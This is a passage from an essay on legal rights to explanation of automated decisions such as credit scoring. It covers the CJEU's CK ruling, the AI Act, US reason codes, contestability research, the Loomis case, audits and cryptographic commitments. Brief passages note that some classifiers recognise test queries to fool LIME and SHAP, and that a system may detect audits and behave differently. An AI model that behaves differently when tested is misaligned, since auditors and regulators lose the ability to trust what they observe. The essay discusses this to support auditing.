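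The company took the authority to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told CK. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic facts about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The decision became final, but the company told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying that the company had already done enough.

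CK then sued the city. Vienna's administrative court had to decide exactly what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check that these were accurate, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

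CK had reason to check the company's account because it seemed to be false. The information the company had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. In 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether she was entitled to enough information to check whether the company's account was true.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. However complex the system, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description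 of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the court did not specify which variations a company must report, so the hypothetical bank could still choose whether to mention the woman's income or her years in the job.

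Companies can no longer refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

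The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. An approximation like LIME's may not meet it, particularly if the bank has not measured how well the approximation matches the network. However, the judgment does not give CK the expert's whole list, so she may have to rely on an authority to check the explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data.

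The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute, as its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. CK's case therefore went back to Vienna, more than five years after she first won.

### Decisions with a person involved

The judgment settles much of the old dispute, although *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided over how much the GDPR guarantees. The main limit is now the word "solely". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right's effectiveness because so many automated decisions fall outside the rule. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the woman has a claim under Article 22 if a loan officer approves whatever the network recommends. She may have no claim if the officer really weighs each case, and she would have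 trouble finding out which the officer does.

Companies that misjudge these limits can face large fines. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, attributes an 825-million-euro fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

The EU may soon rewrite the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn it into a list of cases in which companies may make decisions automatically. For contracts, they could do so even if a person could have made the decision. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must now negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

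A newer law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, may help the loan applicant more. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person also takes part. The applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give her own view, and request a review.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

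The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, which is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Article 86, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

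The right in Article 86 applies even when a loan officer only consults a network, and it covers the whole decision, including how the officer used the score. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc expects the article to have a limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not, so it may add little for loans because of the Consumer Credit Directive. It could matter more in recruitment, where a manager usually makes the final choice.

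It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide, told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted an amending law, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postpones the classification rules and main duties for Annex III systems (the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III) to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of August 2026 did not change.

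Read by itself, Article 86 is already in force. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk has been postponed. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to delay the right. The Omnibus does not resolve this, so a court may have to.

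Two further details favour the lender. The postponed duties include the technical information that a developer must give its customers, so a bank that bought its model may not have what it needs to explain a decision. The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore avoid these duties for years by keeping an old model largely unchanged. Raposo (2026), by contrast, thinks the act demands too much of such systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus only delayed those demands.

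### Reason codes in American credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days, with the specific reasons or an offer to supply them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision, so American credit law avoids the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues object to.

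The reasons are short, and lenders usually choose them from a list of standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "length of employment" or "proportion of balances to credit limits is too high". The official commentary on the rules says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

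If the lender used a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This is probably the most useful part of the notice for many people, because they learn from it where to look for a mistake.

An American notice to the woman in the example might list "income" and "area of residence". She would not learn that 9,000 euros more would have been enough, or that her income mattered more in her postcode than elsewhere. Barocas and colleagues observed that the lender's choice of comparison group can also change which reasons appear.

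The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders may not use a model so complicated that they can't state the specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2023, it said that they may not pick the closest phrase from the official sample form if that phrase doesn't reflect the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit because of particular purchases, for instance, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

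These circulars interpreted the law and did not create new duties. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has since changed its position on disparate impact, so its current leadership may not read the rules as strictly. But the statute itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the bureau cannot repeal it.

### State rules

Some states have extended the idea beyond credit. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, comes closest to a right to a counterfactual explanation. When a company uses profiling to make an important decision about someone, she may question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell her what she could have done to get a different decision and what she could do to get one in future. If the data were wrong, she can have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. But the law exempts banks,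 so someone applying to a bank for a loan would have to rely on the federal notice.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on the use of automated technology to make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and lending. From 1 January 2027, companies will have to notify people before using this technology and, on request, explain its logic and how it produced the outcome. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which raises the same difficulty as the GDPR's restriction to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They also leave out data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which will exclude many loan applications.

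Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require companies to give the main reasons for an adverse decision and let people correct their data and appeal. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

### The burden on the individual

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale predicted many of these difficulties in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They doubted that a right to explanation was a suitable remedy, even if courts read the GDPR generously. People who receive an explanation still have to understand it, judge whether it reveals a breach of the law and act on it, and most lack the time, money and expertise to do so. Edwards and Veale call the belief that information alone protects people the "transparency fallacy" and compare it to the fiction that people read privacy notices before agreeing to them.

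CK's case supports them. Even with a sympathetic authority, a lawyer and a final judgment in her favour, she was still in court years later over a phone contract worth 120 euros a year, when most people would have gone to another phone company.

People can share this burden by acting together. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers requested their data to defend their rights as workers. Turki also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which finds that the proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights. An individual right may therefore be most effective as a source of evidence for unions and other organisations, and the reform could make that evidence harder to obtain.

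Edwards and Veale also object that individual rights miss harms to groups. Everyone a lender refuses could get an accurate explanation without learning that the lender approves one ethnic group far more often than another. They therefore put more hope in duties that a company must meet before it refuses anyone, such as assessing a system's likely effects and having it certified.

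## Challenging a decision after it has been explained

Suppose the bank meets its legal duty and tells the woman that she would have got the loan with another 9,000 euros a year. If she accepts that the refusal was right, she can seek recourse, which means changing her own circumstances so that a later decision is favourable, in this case by finding better-paid work and applying again. If she thinks the refusal was wrong because she would have repaid the loan out of her present income, she can turn to contestation, which means challenging the decision and asking the bank to reverse it.

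The bank's advice to earn more helps an applicant with recourse, but it is useless if she is arguing that she already earns enough. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, object that such advice takes the decision as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the people who designed the system to the people it affects. They also point out that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who hoped counterfactual explanations would help people contest decisions, gave only one example of this, which involved wrong or missing data.

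### Seeing a rule and judging it

To contest a decision, a person has to see the rule behind it and be able to judge that rule. Selbst and Barocas therefore distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should hold. Explanation methods and interpretable models help only with inscrutability.

People usually judge a visible rule by intuition, and sometimes this works well. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia risk associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can tell that something is wrong. Patients with asthma had done better because they went to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. Selbst and Barocas ask how doctors would have judged the model if it had relied on skin cancer instead. Doctors would have had no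 story to explain the link, but it might still have been real.

One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A rejected applicant who learned that her browser had counted against her would probably think the rule absurd. The company's chief analytics officer defended it by saying that people who install a browser are informed consumers. Neither reaction is much evidence of whether the rule works. Selbst and Barocas had the same problem when they discussed the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow until they looked it up, and they suspect the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

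Some legal scholars would forbid a rule that harms a protected group if nobody can explain why it works. Selbst and Barocas reply that this would discard true patterns, and that people use machine learning largely to find patterns they would otherwise miss. Selbst and Barocas want companies to record how they built a system, what they were trying to achieve, which alternatives they rejected and how staff use the results. These records could show, for example, whether a lender designed its model to minimise defaults or to maximise profit.

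### What makes a decision wrong

Even with good records, the woman needs to know what she has to prove. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two ways in which a decision can be wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. They compare three decisions, each of which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }p(x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

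Here $y$ is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. Her true data are $x$, and the data the bank holds are $\tilde x$. The true chance that someone with her data repays is $p$, and the model's estimate of it is $\hat p$. The bank refuses anyone with a default risk above 20 per cent, so the threshold $\tau$ for the chance of repayment is 0.8.

The bank's actual decision is $\hat d(\tilde x)$. It is normatively contestable if it differs from $d^*$, meaning the bank refused someone who would have repaid or lent to someone who would not. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from $d(x)$, meaning a correct estimate from correct data would have put the applicant on the other side of the threshold.

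Many refusals are wrong only in the normative sense. The network estimated the woman's risk of default at 27 per cent. If that is correct, 73 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid. The bank has misjudged all 73, but it has kept to its chosen risk limit, and none of them can prove at the time that they would have repaid. She can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds only if her true risk was below the bank's limit.

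These definitions hold the bank to its own aims, so she doesn't have to persuade it to adopt new ones. This is practical because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court. But the definitions leave out complaints about the aims themselves. If postcodes do predict repayment, the lender by the river may be making epistemically correct decisions while refusing most of group B. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds to research on fairness.

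### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues then asked whether an explanation that conflicts with common sense can prove a decision wrong. They trained a decision tree on German credit records and found a refused applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. According to the counterfactual explanation, the tree would have approved the application if the amount had been 38 higher. LIME gave the amount requested a weight of +0.0614, meaning that a larger loan counted as a sign of lower risk.

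If two almost identical applications deserve the same answer, the tree must have misclassified one of them. That one may be the hypothetical application for 1,382, in which case the bank should have refused both, so the comparison alone does not show that the applicant should have been approved.

The conflict with LIME proves even less. In a simplified example from the paper, the true chance of repayment rises with an input such as income, while the model's estimate falls. One applicant has a true chance of 60 per cent and an estimate of 80 per cent. Another, with a slightly lower income, has a true chance of 55 per cent and an estimate of 90 per cent. If the pass mark is 50 per cent, the model correctly approves both applicants, even though it has the effect of income backwards.

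Freiesleben and colleagues also examined Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts that nearly guarantees the decision for similar applicants, whatever their other details. A simpler tree always refused applicants who had certain kinds of current account and a loan of more than 31 months. They compared this with a rule of thumb that people with loans that long should be accepted if they have certain savings. Ten applicants in the training data fell under both rules, so the tree misjudged them if the rule of thumb is right. A refused applicant without such savings learns nothing about her own case from this comparison. An applicant with them can say that her refusal was wrong, but she could have said so without the Anchor, because the rule of thumb already entitles her to approval.

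All these arguments assume that the intuition is correct, but it often isn't. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old. A very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

The conclusion is sound, although the tree was a weak model. Freiesleben and colleagues had let it overfit, and it classified only 68 per cent of test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70 per cent. Explanations can still help someone contest a decision. If a bank finds that its model favours people for borrowing more, it should recheck the refusals that this fault may have affected. The applicant would still need other evidence to show that her refusal was a mistake.

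### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

The simplest such evidence is a mistake in the data. The bank may have an old employment record for the woman, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. To use the mistake as evidence, she has to see the data the bank holds and find out what result the model would have given with the correct entry. If the correction changes the refusal to an approval, the bank can't keep refusing her without casting doubt on its own model.

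She may also have evidence about something the model leaves out, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student accused of cheating can show her professor earlier drafts of the essay. A borrower like the one in Chan's experiment can show the certificate she earned during a gap in employment. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses extra information as well as possible will, on average, make no more mistakes than without it. But the bank has no model that includes the certificate, so the borrower has to argue that it changes her risk enough to change the decision. The theorem also assumes that the bank has the extra information about every applicant. In practice, applicants will send only what helps them, and the bank would have to allow for that.

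The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as the random numbers at the start of training. If 60 of them refuse the woman and 40 approve her, at least 40 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong})\ge\min\{P(\text{approve}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

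where the probabilities are taken over all the models the bank could equally well have chosen. This is weaker than finding a wrong entry, because the 60 may be right. But it would be hard for the bank to defend a refusal that depended on which random numbers it happened to use. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to tell people how far the models disagree about them.

They acknowledge that this would be expensive. A bank would have to train several models to the same standard, answer people's submissions, and let customers query a system it would prefer to keep private. But they argue that a right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that a bank that cannot provide the evidence should perhaps not automate the decision.

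### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had access to some of this evidence. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

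Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis argued that he could not check his score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected this argument. The Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed about his history, including his 12 earlier arrests, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

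So Loomis could look for incorrect data and offer evidence for overruling the score, but he could not find out how either would affect the score itself. If two of the 12 arrests had belonged to someone else, he could have said so, but he could not have shown that the correct number would have moved him out of the high-risk group. The secrecy also affected the court. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court never established who was right, and allowed the use of sex because it thought this made the scores more accurate.

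The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include a score must also carry warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

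The decision was unanimous, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. But Loomis might have lost even if he had seen the formula, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. When a person makes the final decision, proving that the software was wrong may not be enough to overturn it.

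### What happened in 168 cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, surveyed 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, including Loomis's. He describes five ways in which a challenge can fail, which would look like this for a refused borrower:

1. The bank gives her no reason.
2. It gives her a reason but no means of checking it.
3. She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
4. The bank hears her appeal but has no standards for deciding it.
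5. She wins, but nobody corrects the decision.

Explanations address only the lack of a reason. Stewart judged this to be the main obstacle in 7 per cent of the cases, and lack of evidence to be the main obstacle in about three-quarters. These shares describe only disputes that reached a court or regulator, and people who never learn why they were refused may rarely sue.

He then compared the results by how much evidence the challengers had obtained. He counted a case as won if it produced a favourable judgment, an order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars.

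| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those without it. The one win without access was in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators reversed a mass lockout from unemployment benefits. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with access, those who had received a detailed explanation and those who had received none both won 94 per cent of the time. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

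The plaintiffs in six cases against online platforms lost even though Stewart codes them as having had full access. He attributes these losses to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Evidence is useful only if the law recognises the complaint, so an American borrower with proof of an unintended disparity could face the same difficulty if courts accept the CFPB's reading of the credit act.

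### How far to trust the survey

Access probably does not explain the whole gap between 101 of 109 and 1 of 11, and Stewart does not claim that it caused the wins. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Plaintiffs may drop a case when the evidence shows nothing wrong, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong.

The coding adds to the problem, because Stewart did all of it himself. In borderline cases he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims stayed general. A well-prepared case was therefore more likely to count as one with access. The paper is also inconsistent about the small group without access. Its tables give 11 or 13 resolved cases, and its case list contains 14. The text describes three cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as lost despite access, but the list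 records all three as having none.

The survey is also generous in what it counts as a win. It counts the Austrian customer CK as having won with full access, although the European judgment sent her back to a court in Vienna. It also counts the case of the American hospital algorithm, although academic researchers uncovered the bias. It is plausible that people rarely win when they can't examine the system, but the evidence for this pattern comes from very few cases.

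In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The commission could compare results across applicants and show that the company's software filtered out people over 55. A rejected applicant would have seen only her own rejection. In Stewart's survey, government agencies obtained evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer obtained it in 23 of 32.

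### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes giving individuals a way to produce evidence without suing. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to run up to 50 altered versions of her application through the same model and see the scores. She would choose the changes herself, unlike with a counterfactual explanation. If a change that should be irrelevant raised her score above the pass mark, or moved it by more than 15 percentile points, she would have grounds for appeal and the company would have to justify the difference. If the company had not kept the old model, the presumption would be in her favour. Stewart presents these numbers as starting points for regulators to adjust.

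In one invented example, Maria, who is 58, applies for an engineering job and scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71.

By Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning, Maria has shown only that the model treats two similar applicants differently, and its decision on the younger version may be the wrong one. This hardly matters for a claim of age discrimination, since the unequal treatment is itself the complaint. If the woman at the bank has no such claim, the most useful test would be to correct a wrong entry and run her application again.

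Companies may object that applicants would use the tests to learn what to write. Stewart answers that 50 queries are far too few to map a complicated model, and that trained testers have sent matched pairs of applicants to American landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. People could still pool their queries, and for fraud detection he would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests. Companies could also cheat by recognising test queries and treating them more fairly than real ones, as classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP already do. Stewart would have regulators run unannounced tests and require companies to log whether they process test queries differently.

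Selbst and Barocas raise a different worry about letting people experiment with a model. Someone who tries a few changes tends to settle on the simplest rule that fits the results, and with a complicated model that rule is often wrong. She might blame her postcode when it mattered only in combination with her income.

The cost of testing is hard to estimate. About 4 per cent of American consumers dispute their credit reports each year, at a cost of 5 to 10 dollars per dispute, and Stewart concludes from this that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. This may be too low, because checking an entry in a credit file is simpler than keeping every old model working and hearing appeals about its scores. Applicants would also have to work out which changes to try, and Stewart expects most would need help from a legal aid lawyer, a union or a publicly funded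 testing service.

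## Disclosure, audits and liability

People who challenge an algorithmic decision rarely win without evidence. A single refused applicant is badly placed to collect it, but others can do it for her. Even if nobody finds out why the network refused her, the bank could publish how often the network wrongly refuses customers from each group, an outside auditor could test the network, and a court could make the bank pay for any harm.

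### What developers publish

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the best-known format for describing a model. A model card is a short document in which the developer states what the model is for, which uses to avoid, what data was used to train and test it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a similar document for training data. The woman could learn from a model card whether the bank had trained its network to predict repayment or profit from late fees, which she could not learn from LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals.

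Developers often leave such documents incomplete. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives developers of large general-purpose models one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people used the models.

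The drop is partly due to tougher indicators and the addition of several low-scoring companies. The index also counts disclosures regardless of what they reveal, so a company could score well by thoroughly documenting a harmful model.

### Canada's register of government systems

Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first governments to list their own systems in public registers. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. Government employees are the intended users of about 86 per cent of the systems, which do jobs such as translating, summarising and searching documents. Many entries list faster work as an expected benefit, but few describe how staff learn to use the system, how often it makes mistakes, or how free staff are to disregard it.

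These omissions matter most when a system affects outsiders. Canada's border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag automatically leads to a search or is only one factor among many.

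Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. It also has no entry for Chinook, which immigration officers have used since 2018 to summarize visa applications. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel and not an AI system, which may explain its absence. But if an officer refuses an applicant after reading only a summary, the effect on the applicant is the same whether or not the software is classified as AI.

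Canada also requires departments to assess the likely impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a study that found public assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, although some of those tools may not have needed one. They conclude that registers like Canada's risk giving the appearance of accountability without the substance. This seems a little harsh, because their own study needed the register to count the organisations missing from it and to find that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the systems.

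### A published assessment and the people it concerns

The immigration department did publish an assessment of another system, which sorts visitor visa applications by risk. A department produces such an assessment by answering a questionnaire, which covers matters such as whether the system affects people's rights and whether they can appeal. Each answer earns points, and the total places the system at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards the department must adopt. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment and a peer review of the system with discussions among visa applicants on Reddit.

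The applicants compared experiences to try to work out how the department made its decisions. The documents described the system as transparent, but applicants could not learn from them what had counted in their own cases. The documents presented the procedure as uniform, although applicants' experiences depended heavily on where they came from. The questionnaire did not adequately capture the harm that long, uncertain waits did to applicants and their families.

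People who post on Reddit may not be typical applicants, and some may blame software for decisions that officers made themselves. Even so, a department can answer every question on such a form honestly and still tell applicants very little they can use.

### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the assumption that people who can see inside a system can hold its owners to account. Disclosure changes little unless someone has the power to act on it, and an organisation that does not mind criticism can carry on as before. An organisation can also hide something by releasing so much material that nobody finds it.

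Even a reader who finds the right file may learn little from it. Code does not show how staff use a program's results, and a developer who updates a system every week may have changed it before an outsider finishes reading. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend examining the people and institutions that use a system as well as its software. They also object that transparency leaves checking to individuals. Edwards and Veale made a similar objection to the right to an explanation.

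These are good reasons to attach a consequence to disclosure, so that a bad figure obliges someone to do something.

### An answer to claims of secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat banks, employers and public agencies as agents that make decisions partly on the public's behalf. An agent may cut corners or favour its own interests, and secrecy helps it avoid being caught, so it makes little sense to let the agent decide what stays secret.

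Organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the system or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an organisation can safely publish its error rates for each group and the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. If the bank reported that it wrongly refuses 8 per cent of the reliable borrowers in one group, applicants would not learn what to write on the form, nor competitors how to build the network.

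The figures have to be separate for each group. In one example, a system with an overall error rate of 10 per cent is wrong 3 per cent of the time for one group and 35 per cent for another.

Under their proposal, a large disparity or a lopsided pattern of errors would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. Errors would be lopsided if, for instance, the bank refused many good borrowers but hardly ever accepted a bad one. The bank could rebut the presumption by justifying the figures. If it failed, it would have to disclose more, such as its training data or the outcome the model predicts. Some of this information might go only to an auditor or regulator.

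At that stage the bank could still object that applicants would game the system, but Cofone and Strandburg think this is a serious risk only when four conditions hold. The model must rely on an input that is only loosely tied to what the bank wants to know. Applicants must be able to change that input, and to do so with little effort or expense. The change must also not make them better borrowers. Publishing that age counts is harmless because applicants cannot change their age. If people pay off debts because they learn that debts count, the bank gets safer customers.

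Trade secrecy also has limits as an excuse for not disclosing how a system works. It is supposed to let inventors recover their costs before competitors copy their work. If a public agency pays a company to build a custom system, the contract already covers those costs.

The proposal's weak point is that the bank may not know its error rates, because it doesn't find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the rates from test data or a closer review of some cases, and they would treat failure to produce any estimate as a warning sign. The bank could also lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, if it were willing to bear the losses.

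The presumption would also arise often, because groups that default at different rates usually have different error rates even under a carefully built model, as Chouldechova's formula shows. This is tolerable if a disparity only requires the bank to justify itself and does not count as proof of discrimination.

### What auditors can learn from outside

An audit tests a system's behaviour or records against a stated standard, and an auditor can learn a lot from outputs alone. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries to three commercial programs that classified people by sex. They found, without needing to see any code, that the programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but that one misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

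Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies named in the first audit had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, without anyone having to explain why the programs misjudged any particular face. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The comparison involves only five companies, but it suggests that publicity, and not just general technical progress, led to the improvement.

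That audit was unusually easy because the right answers were known and anyone could buy access to the programs. An outside tester can also submit matched applications that differ only in a name, or compare approval rates between groups. But the tester cannot tell from outputs alone what a developer trained a model to predict, or how it would behave in situations the tester did not think to try. A system may also detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests.

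Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. With the model's weights, they can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also examine its internal representations, as Karvonen and Marks did with hiring models, or retrain it to see whether it has abilities that normal testing misses. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the code and the company's own test results. These records can show what the developers trained a model to predict, which was the source of the bias in the American hospital algorithm.

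### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An auditor who reads a bank's code still cannot be sure that the bank used it to decide a particular person's application. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes that a decision-maker prove that it chose one rule in advance and applied it to everyone, without revealing the rule.

The bank first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It combines its rule $f$ with a long secret random number $r$ and runs them through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code and is practically impossible to reverse. Before it accepts any applications, it publishes the code:

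$$c=H(f,r)$$

The bank cannot later substitute another rule, because it has no feasible way to find one that gives the same code. When it decides on the woman's data $x$, it sends her the result $y$ and a proof that it knows an $f$ and an $r$ for which

$$H(f,r)=c\quad\text{and}\quad f(x)=y$$

This is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces her that both statements are true and reveals nothing else about the rule. A simpler example shows how such a proof can work. A man who cannot tell red from green holds a red ball and a green ball behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to a friend and asks whether he did. They repeat this 20 times. If the friend couldn't tell the balls apart either, she would have to guess, and would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still does not know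 which ball is red.

When a decision involves chance, as in the American diversity visa lottery that Kroll and colleagues use as an example, the agency must also prove that it could not pick random numbers to favour particular people.

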